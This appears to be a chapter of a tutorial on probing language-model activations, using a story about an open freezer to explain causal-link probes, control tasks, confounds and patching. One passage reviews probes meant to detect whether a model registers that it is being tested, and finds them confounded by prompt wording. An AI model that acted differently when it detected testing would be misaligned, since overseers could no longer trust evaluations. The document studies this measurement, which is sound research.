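The layer that works best on held-out passages may not work best on a new kind of text. Yen fitted probes to question-answering passages, some of which contained a false answer, and then applied them to claims about biographies in which he had altered a year. The probes had to distinguish claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the altered one. On held-out passages of the original kind, accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On the biographies, the AUC was only 0.63 at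 layer 20 but 0.98 at layer 28. The 0.98 calls for caution, because some randomly chosen directions scored about 0.9 at the same layer.

What a probe's result can mean depends on which token the probe reads. A probe at the word "open" in Nadia's story may only recognise the word, and no probe can find a completed link to the water until the model has reached the last sentence. Even then, the information may not be at the token the researchers chose. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used probes to detect whether a sentence contradicted something earlier in the story, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. The probes were about 80% accurate at the last token of that sentence. At the end of the story, accuracy usually fell, and for the smaller models it was close to chance. The models may have lost the information, or it may have stayed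 at the earlier token, still available to later tokens through attention.

A probe placed after a question has the opposite problem. Suppose the story continues "Why was the floor wet? Because", and the probe reads the activation at "Because". The model is about to produce the next word, so that activation may already contain the beginning of an answer, such as "Nadia" or "the freezer". The probe could score perfectly by reading that answer, even if the model linked the cause to the effect only after the question. Putting the question before the story doesn't avoid the problem, because the model can then look for the answer as it processes each sentence.

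Valer and colleagues kept the two apart by running each text through the model twice. In one run, they gave the model an instruction, the text and a cue for the answer, and recorded its answers. In the other, they gave it only the text. Their probe had to predict the answers from the activations of the second run, which the instruction could not have influenced. In one model, Llama 3.1, the probe came close to predicting the answers about a sentence's tense. This method needs no human labels, but the probe's target is the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Llama 3.1 was poor at recognising subjective statements, and the probe could still approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers.

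A token can also reveal a future event, because it sometimes contains both the end of one sentence and the start of the next. Jung and colleagues therefore discarded any position whose token contained later story text.

### Keeping minimal pairs together

When researchers have few stories, they usually test a probe by cross-validation. They divide the stories into, say, ten groups called folds. They fit the probe to nine folds, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every fold. Both members of a minimal pair must be in the same fold.

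The two versions of Nadia's story have almost identical activations because they share most of their content, including Nadia, the dog and the kitchen. If the "open" version is in the training folds and the "shut" version is in the test fold, the training story most like the test story has the opposite label. A probe that has partly memorised its training stories will therefore wrongly predict "open".

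Yen at first made this mistake with question-answering examples that came in pairs with opposite labels. He split the examples at random between the training and held-out sets, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far worse than guessing. When he kept both members of each pair in the same set, it rose to 0.56.

Near-copies with the *same* label have the opposite effect and can inflate a probe's score. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes probes that scored close to a perfect AUC of 1.0 even on control data that should have contained no signal. The random split had put exact or near duplicates of some activations in both the training and test sets. Keeping duplicates in the same fold removed the leak. The same precaution applies to paraphrases, translations and different events from one story. A stricter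 test would hold out whole scenarios, so that a probe trained on stories about freezers and fridges would have to work on a story about a bath tap left running.

de Langis and colleagues kept their pairs together in ten folds. They had only 25 pairs, though, so a single story was worth two percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between layers or models mean little.

### Probes for links and whole statements

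Researchers can use a probe on one activation to tell whether a door is open. A causal link involves two events, so this kind of probe is less suited to detecting it, and researchers have several other designs for that.

| Design | What the probe receives | What it could output for Nadia's story |
|---|---|---|
| Single-event probe | The activation at one token | "The freezer is open" |
| Pairwise probe | The activations of two events | "The open door caused the water" |
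| Attention-score probe | The strength of attention within and between two clauses | "The clauses are causally related" |
| Propositional probe | The activations of all tokens | "Freezer: open. Pantry: shut." |

The pairwise design comes from edge probing, which *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced for grammatical and semantic relations within a sentence. The researcher marks two stretches of text, and the probe predicts the label of the edge, or relation, between them. The probe receives only the activations inside those stretches, so any information about how they are related must already be in those activations. For causal links, the labels can be that the first event caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither. Some training stories must mention the effect before the cause, or the probe can get the direction right from the order of the sentences.

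The obvious method, fitting a logistic probe to the two activations joined end to end, can't learn which cause goes with which effect, because the probe only adds a score for the first event to a score for the second. Suppose it scores two true causal links above the cut-off, one from an open freezer to water on the floor and the other from an open birdcage to a parrot on the curtain rail. It must then also score at least one of the false pairs, freezer with parrot or birdcage with water, above the cut-off, because the two false pairs have the same combined score as the two true ones.

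A simple probe could still find the link between two events if the activation at the later event already includes information about the earlier one. Otherwise, the probe must combine the two activations, either by multiplying them, as in h₁·Mh₂, where M is a table of weights, or by passing them through a small neural network. If M is symmetric, swapping the events gives the same score, so the probe can detect a link but not its direction.

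Pairwise probes also need a baseline. Fletcher and Bloom divided the donkey story into 19 states, which form 171 pairs. If 25 of these pairs had causal links, a probe that always answered "no link" would be right 85% of the time.

Attention-score probes use the attention between tokens instead of the contents of each clause. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, reasoned that a model must use attention to relate two clauses, because nothing else connects their tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, they recorded the strongest attention within the first clause, within the second and between the two. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 3,072 numbers for any pair of clauses, whatever their length. A small neural network, trained on labels from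 human-annotated texts, then uses these numbers to predict one of 17 relations, including causal ones. The scores show where information came from, but not what the information was. Strong attention from "water" to "freezer" could mean that the model connects the two events, or only that the words often occur together.

Propositional probes are the most ambitious design because they output whole statements. The version by Feng and colleagues works in two stages. In the first, separate probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods from each token's activation. Each probe has one difference-of-means direction per possible value and outputs the value whose direction best matches the activation, or none if no match is strong enough.

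The second stage is to work out which values belong together. In the sentence about Nadia's freezer and pantry, for example, finding the words "open" and "shut" isn't enough to tell which door is open. The researchers took texts such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and shifted the activations to erase the information about who lived where, so that the model should do no better than chance. They then searched for directions in which nudging a name and a country together made the right answer more likely again. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough to represent the pairing. The finished probe matches each country, job or food with the name most similar to it along those directions.

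Each test text contained six facts. The probe recovered all six, with no false additions, in 97% of template texts but only 55% of the rewritten stories. On the stories, the overlap between its statements and the true ones was still 0.90, so when it erred, it usually made only one or two mistakes. Asking the model directly gave an overlap of 0.98. When the researchers replaced their fifty directions with random ones, overlap on the stories fell to 0.32, so the pairing stage contributed to the probe's accuracy.

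The probe was more useful when the model's answers were unreliable. The researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts. The model's own answers were then all correct for 7% of the texts, down from 100%, but the probe still got 98% of the texts completely right.

With three people, the method couldn't clearly distinguish the second from the third. A later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), found a subspace for such pairings that kept its structure when the text was shuffled, although its position varied between contexts.

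*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the probe can only output statements built from names and values the researchers listed in advance, so it can't report a fact they hadn't anticipated. The statements in this experiment were also all fixed facts about people, such as where Carol lives and what she eats, and none described an event or its cause.

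## What does high probe accuracy leave undecided?

Suppose researchers write 50 stories like Nadia's, fit a probe to predict whether the freezer caused the water, and find that it labels 80% of the held-out stories correctly. The model's activations may record the causal link. But the probe may instead have memorised which words go with which label, learned to detect the word "open", or scored well by chance on the stories chosen for testing. Researchers can check for each of these, though every check misses something. Even if the activations do record the link, the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses it.

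### How much can a probe learn by itself?

A linear probe can fit even random labels on its training stories when it has more adjustable values than stories. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values. It fits 50 stories perfectly if its output is +1 for every "yes" story and −1 for every "no" story. That gives 50 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which almost always have infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels. They have no solution only in special cases, such as when two stories have identical activations but opposite labels.

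Testing on held-out stories shows when a probe has only fitted its training data. But a probe can still do well on new stories by memorising which label goes with which word, because the same words recur. If most of the training stories that mention a freezer are labelled "yes", a probe that outputs "yes" whenever a freezer is mentioned will do well on the test stories too.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise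 each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

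The linear probe and the large network did equally well on the real tags. But the large network learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's activations encode grammar. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular precaution, didn't reliably help.

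Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on layer 1 were slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify words more easily from layer 1 and use them as a shortcut.

A control task for stories has to imitate the shortcut that researchers suspect the probe is using. If they suspect it relies on which appliance is named, they could give each appliance a random label, such as "yes" for freezers and "no" for dishwashers, and keep it in every story. If they suspect position, they can follow *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), whose probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to success more often, so a probe could do well by using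 position alone. One control gave all activations from the same position a shared random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected more than position. Stories need a similar control because causes tend to come early in them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticised control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They pointed out that the ideal solver of Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people memorise much of their language too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether success on the control task's random tags comes from the probe alone, because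 the task requires only the word's identity, which the activations contain. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on these tags, although another experiment in the paper had suggested that this probe learned least by itself.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. They imagined that Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, she sends them in blocks. Bob has no probe at first, so the first block costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

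L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier blocks),

where the sum runs over all the later labels.

Suppose the yes-or-no labels for 80 stories are sent in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.7 in the second block, 0.8 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth, these blocks take 5.1, 6.4 and 6.1 bits, for a total of about 28 bits. If the labels were random and the probe never did better than 0.5, the total would be 80 bits. A probe that needs only a few examples therefore gives a short code.

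On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

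But any regularity that is easy to learn shortens the description length, including an unwanted one. If every story with a causal link contains the word "open" and the others don't, a probe will learn this from a few examples and give a very short code.

### Can activations contain more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more fundamental objection. Let Y be a label, such as whether the freezer caused the water, and let h be the activations. The mutual information I(Y; h) is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Y. Because the model computes h from the text alone,

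I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; text).

By the data-processing inequality, a computation can lose information about its input but can't add any. If no two texts produce the same activations, an ideal decoder could recover the text from them, so no information is lost. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the cause of the water as the text of Nadia's story does. The researchers concluded that probing with perfect probes could reveal something about language but nothing about the activations.

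They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. When they did this with BERT, another early language model, its activations gave at most about 12% more information about grammatical relations than fixed word vectors did. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was zero or negative in six of eleven languages. A negative gain is impossible in theory, and the researchers attributed it to the probes' limited training data.

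Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted one, since somebody with unlimited computing power could break the code. The decrypted version is still far more useful. They built on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who defined information relative to what an observer can compute. For a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, usable information is

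I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average −log p(correct label) that any probe in the family can reach using h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Computation can create this kind of information. A linear probe on word counts can't detect that an open but unplugged freezer explains nothing, but a linear probe on a middle layer might if earlier layers have already computed this.

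This reply seems right for situation models. A human reader's situation model also contains nothing beyond what the text and the reader's knowledge determine, but it is useful because the reader has already worked out part of the answer. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction was a reasonable aim but thought nobody had defined it rigorously enough. The definition above is rigorous only after a researcher has chosen a family of probes, so the claim that a cause is decodable is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe.

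Hewitt and colleagues also improved how researchers compare activations with a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score penalises the activations for lacking information the baseline has. For example, a layer might no longer record the word "open" but still record that the food has thawed. Their method, conditional probing, fits one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and activations together. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the activations add. For parts of speech in ELMo's second layer, this method raised the estimate from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

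### Skewed labels and small samples

Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 92 of 100 objects are absent from a scene, a probe that always outputs "absent" scores 92%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each label. The same probe gets every absent object right and every present one wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used balanced accuracy to score their probes on short stories about blame, in which a character may or may not have intended an action or foreseen its result. They also weighted the training loss so that both labels counted equally.

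Balanced accuracy can't make up for a shortage of examples. With only eight positive examples, each one changes the score by more than six percentage points. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) had this problem with causality. Its probe sorted words from fiction into time, space, causality, character and "others", with an overall accuracy of 94%, against 47% for a control probe. But only 25 words were labeled "causality", 17 in the training set and eight in the test set. They were repetitions of only seven different words, mostly connectives, the class that includes "because". The paper warns that the probe may have learned those words instead of a general representation of narrative causation.

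Researchers can estimate how much a probe's score varies by chance. For a probe with a true accuracy of p, the score on n independent stories has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If a probe scores 80% on 50 stories, the estimated standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many stories.

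Minimal pairs complicate the standard error because the two stories in a pair aren't independent. If a probe always got both stories right or both wrong, the 50 stories would count as only 25 independent ones, and the standard error would be 8 points. But a probe that uses only what the two versions share, such as the dog or the kitchen, gives both the same label, so it always gets exactly one right and scores 50% with no chance variation. Researchers can instead count a pair as correct only if the probe labels both versions correctly. Independent guesses would then score 25% on average, and a probe that gives both versions the same label would score zero.

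### Confounds

Even a selective probe tested on thousands of balanced stories may predict the right label from something other than what it is meant to detect. A probe for "the freezer caused the water" could be using the word "open", the order of events or how unexpected the last sentence was.

*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own probes. It compared sentences like "Larry stopped the car" with sentences like "Larry caused the car to stop", which suggests that Larry did it in some unusual way. Probes distinguished the two kinds with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer, which seemed to show that the activations recorded this difference in meaning. The researchers then tested sentences with grammar similar to the longer form but no such suggestion, such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt". Probes distinguished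 these from the short causal sentences with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy, so the original probes had mostly detected whether one clause was embedded in another.

Researchers had to suspect grammar before they could write those control sentences. Other checks need less foresight.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the basic text-only classifier. It fits the same logistic regression to word counts instead of activations, giving less weight to words that most of the texts contain. The study also tried pairs of words, short strings of characters and the length of the text, and kept the best as its baseline.

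Text-only classifiers can score well above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require. Guessing would score 16.7%, but a classifier based on word counts reached 73%. A probe that scored 75% would be far above chance but would have found almost nothing beyond what the wording reveals. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified steps in a model's reasoning better than text-only classifiers overall, but the text-only classifier did slightly better at identifying the step of breaking a problem into parts, because that step often contains stock phrases.

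A stricter test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deliberately misleading queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes got all three labels right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. The two sentences about Nadia's freezer and pantry doors provide a similar test for stories, since their word counts are the same.

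A probe could beat a word-counting classifier even if the activations encoded only a little grammar and no situation model, because word counts can't represent who did what to whom. Another language model's summary of the text is a stronger baseline, but it may itself describe part of the situation, so a tie with it wouldn't show that the activations lack a situation model.

Researchers can also fit the probe to a network with the same design but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. Similarly, a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted better than chance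 whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

A model with random weights still carries information about its input words, which a probe can use. When Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo above its lowest layer, probes still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Description length differed much more, at 294,000 bits for the randomised model and 192,000 for the trained one. For some other properties, probes on a randomised model do little or no better than chance. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for separating true from false statements had an AUC of 1.0 on a trained Llama model and 0.50 to 0.58 on a randomised one.

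If a probe is more accurate on a trained model than on an untrained one, training contributed something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, and it is low for stories, because the model may have learned only that freezers and water go together.

**Shuffled labels.** If a probe does well even after researchers shuffle the labels, the experiment has a flaw, such as duplicates across the training and test sets. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran this check on 13 models, and accuracy on a three-way task fell from between 69% and 91% to about 33%, which is chance. But shuffling breaks the connection between the label and everything in the text, so a probe that relies only on the word "open" also falls to chance and passes the check. It would help to shuffle labels only among stories that contain "open", as the position control above shuffled them within each position.

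High accuracy leaves undecided whether a probe will work on new wording and new scenarios. A probe that has learned about freezers leaking should still work if the story says that Nadia "forgot to shut" the door or left it "ajar". Yu and colleagues also tested new scenarios, using stories they had built from templates. They divided the stories into eight types of scenario, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't rely on a familiar plot. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes could lose much of their accuracy when researchers only shortened the prompt, while probes transferred from one model to another changed by only about one point. The study suggests that the best probes for a single model may rely on features that predict the label well but only for one style of prompt.

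### How far does a probe depend on its prompts?

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by difference of means, comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher.

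Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task texts identical. On four models of different sizes, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and both of the earlier results fell within this range. Correlations across only four models are unstable, but when Noël split the test items in half, each pair's trend was similar in both halves. Two more model families also showed both positive and negative trends.

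The directions changed with the wording. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimated that a fair comparison of models would need about nine pairs of wordings even on favourable assumptions, whereas researchers normally use one.

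The test data were also confounded, because the "test" examples were multiple-choice questions and the others were real users' requests. A word-count classifier could separate the two with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in one of the earlier studies.

Noël's results don't show that models fail to recognize tests, and they may not carry over fully to probes for stories. But the same problem could arise in a story experiment if every "open" story uses the phrase "left the freezer door open". The probe would then measure that phrase along with the freezer's state, and adding more stories with the same phrase wouldn't separate the two.

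Researchers might try to measure the confound and subtract it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested this approach on a different problem, using probes to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Such probes also pick up differences in topic and style between the seen and unseen questions. Braun estimated how well a probe could separate sets that differed only in these features, and subtracted that estimate at each layer. Braun then compared the remainder with the results for shuffled labels, refitting the probe after every shuffle.

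The method worked in simulations but not on real models. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 1% of the time. But the correction was an estimate, and it varied more from one split of the data to another than the shuffled results did. When Braun accounted for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he drew no conclusion.

Suppose one probe for causal links and another for unexpected endings each have a standard error of 5.7 points. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 8 points. With 50 stories, it is therefore better to write stories without the confound than to correct for it afterwards by subtracting one score from the other.

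### What does a failed probe show?

A probe that scores no better than chance doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists inferring absence from a probe's failure among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A probe of the wrong type may miss information that is present in a model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe got only 32% right, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to draw on, got 88% right on the same model. With random labels, the attention probe scored 28%, so it hadn't simply learned the task on its own. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model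 had not yet settled on an answer.

But a more powerful probe can also learn more of the task itself. When Hewitt and Liang predicted grammatical relations between words, their simplest probe scored 89.0% and a neural network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Selectivity fell from 6.6 points to 1.9, however, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from information that the simple probe missed. Barez and colleagues advise particular caution when a linear probe fails and a more complex one succeeds.

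Researchers may also be using the probe on the wrong layer or token, as may have happened with the vegetarian-and-cheeseburger probes at the end of the story. They can check for such errors by training the same kind of probe, on the same layer and token, to detect something the activations almost certainly contain, such as whether the last sentence mentions water. If that probe fails too, the method is probably at fault.

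Small samples can hide real effects as easily as they produce false ones. With 50 independent test stories and two equally common labels, a probe must get at least 32 right (64%) for its accuracy to be significantly above chance at the usual 5% level. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would reach that score only about a third of the time.

A failed probe is more informative when researchers compare it with the model's answers. For example, a probe might find no link between a broken freezer and a wet floor in a story where one caused the other. If the model can't explain the wet floor either, it may have missed the connection. If it correctly names the freezer as the cause, the probe may have missed a link that was there, or the model may have made the link only after reading the question.

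## How can we test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

Even if a probe passes every check for shortcuts, the model may not use the information the probe finds. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Information a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks record information that is useless for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so recording tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the training data mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

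Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was again almost the same for both kinds of training data. In a simpler experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random elsewhere in the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

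The state of a door is bound to help a language model predict some text, but the model may not use it for a particular prediction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. A probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and erasing them reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing the same number of random directions from the activations reduced it only to 90%. Another probe detected where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing that information didn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy.

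Across six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property affected BERT's word predictions. But Elazar and colleagues could call a property unused only for the layer and task they tested. They suggested that BERT might have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When they hid that word, erasing the starts of phrases reduced BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points.

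A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes recovered the direction of cause and effect with at least 94% accuracy on questions that contradict common sense and that the model got wrong.

### Erasing, shifting and patching

Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention. We can illustrate them with the two-number activations from the earlier probe example, (1.2, −0.4) for the "open" story and (0.2, 0.1) for the "shut" story.

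**Erasure** removes the part of an activation h that lies along chosen directions. If the columns of V are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new activation is h − VVᵀh. For a single direction v, this is h − (v·h)v. The difference-of-means direction in the example is (1.0, −0.5), or about (0.89, −0.45) when scaled to length 1. Erasing it turns both activations into (0.08, 0.16), so later layers could not use that activation to distinguish the stories.

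**Shifting**, also called steering, adds a multiple α of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv. With α = 1.12, it moves the "shut" activation to (1.2, −0.4), where the "open" one was. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and shifting it along one direction leaves most of the differences between two stories in place.

**Activation patching** replaces the whole activation at one token and layer with the activation from another run of the model. Here, h(open) would replace h(shut).

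| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing directions | The model relied on something in those directions, provided that erasing random ones does less damage | The model didn't need the information there, or another copy survived |
| Shifting along a direction | The direction can influence the answer | This direction has no effect at the strengths tested, but others might |
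| Patching one token | The activation there can carry a difference that matters to the answer | The difference doesn't matter, or later tokens have already picked it up |

Researchers usually take the direction for a shift from a probe. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) instead compute it from the model's output, for example by finding the shift that most favours "are" over "is" after "The key". This avoids relying on a probe that may divide the activations differently from the model. But it would be circular as a test for a situation model, because a shift chosen to make "freezer" more likely will do so whether or not the model represents the door.

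### Patching Nadia's story

To use patching on the freezer story, researchers can add the words "The water came from the" to both versions and compare the model's next-word probabilities for "freezer" and "sink".

1. They run the "open" version and save its activations.
2. They run the "shut" version and record how strongly the model favours "freezer" over "sink".
3. They run the "shut" version again, but at one layer they replace the activation at "shut" with the saved activation at "open".
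4. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and they measure its preference again.

Let D be log p(freezer) − log p(sink). Suppose D is 3 for the "open" version, −1 for the "shut" version and 2 for the "shut" version after patching. The patch has restored (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the difference between the two versions. The model now gives "freezer" a higher probability than "sink", even though its input is still the "shut" version.

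This result means more in some layers than in others. In the first layers, the activation at "open" contains little more than the word, so patching it is almost the same as editing the story. In later layers, the patch may fail because attention has already copied the information that the door was shut to the tokens after "shut". Patching the last token in the last layers nearly always works, but only because it copies the answer the model is about to give.

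*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports this movement in simple sentences. Models read "the linguist will see the student" and then had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Patching the first sentence's subject worked in early layers, and patching the last token worked in late layers. The most informative tokens to patch in Nadia's story are therefore those in between, such as "water" or the full stop after "floor".

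Models also differ in where they store such information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched activations while models wrote rhyming couplets, to test whether this changed the second line's rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the position where patching changed the rhyme shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word, and patching the line break had no effect. Testing only the line break would have missed the information in two of the three models.

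Researchers also can't tell from a successful patch which information mattered. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that patching replaces everything in the activation at once. Suppose that patching the activation at "water" makes the model favour the freezer. That activation might contain the causal link, or only the fact that the door is open.

The story in which the dog tips over its bowl beside the open freezer can help to separate these possibilities. Researchers can copy the activation at "water" from this story into the "shut" run. If the model again favours the freezer, the open door was enough to produce the effect. If only the activation from the original story has this effect, the activation must depend on what caused the water, which is much better evidence of a causal link.

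### Why erasing one direction proves little

Many researchers erase a probe's direction and check whether the model's performance drops. If it does, they conclude that the model needed the information, and if not, that it didn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because erasing the direction usually leaves the information in the model.

Erasing the direction a probe uses may not show whether the model uses the information, because the model may store it more than once. Suppose an activation stores the door's state y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Erasing that direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the rest of the model uses the first number, its answers get worse even though the activation still contains y. If it uses the second, its answers stay the same even though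 they still depend on y.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of reorderings, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Training each kind four times on each task gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, after Jiang erased one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

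The remedy was to fit a probe, erase its direction and repeat until no new probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. Erasing one direction had reduced the networks' performance on the first two tasks by at most 4.9%. Repeated erasure removed 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while erasing the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The networks therefore depended heavily on information they had seemed not to use.

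The same happened on the odd-or-even task in two larger, pretrained models. Repeated erasure removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random directions removed only 1% to 2%. But the results varied widely between training runs, and probes often still beat chance when erasure reached the limit. A linear probe also can't detect information that remains in a nonlinear form.

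Repeated erasure can instead remove too much. In the bracket task, it removed 100 of an activation's 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones was enough to lower the networks' performance by 31% to 64%. The comparison was fairer with 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% of its performance when Jiang erased the probes' directions and 4% when the directions were random.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found the same problem when they repeated part of the original work on BERT. To erase detailed parts of speech, the repeated method needed 765 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. BERT then predicted 15% of words correctly, but random erasure of the same size did even more damage, leaving 5%. The result therefore said nothing about parts of speech in particular.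 (For broad parts of speech, the original conclusion held.)

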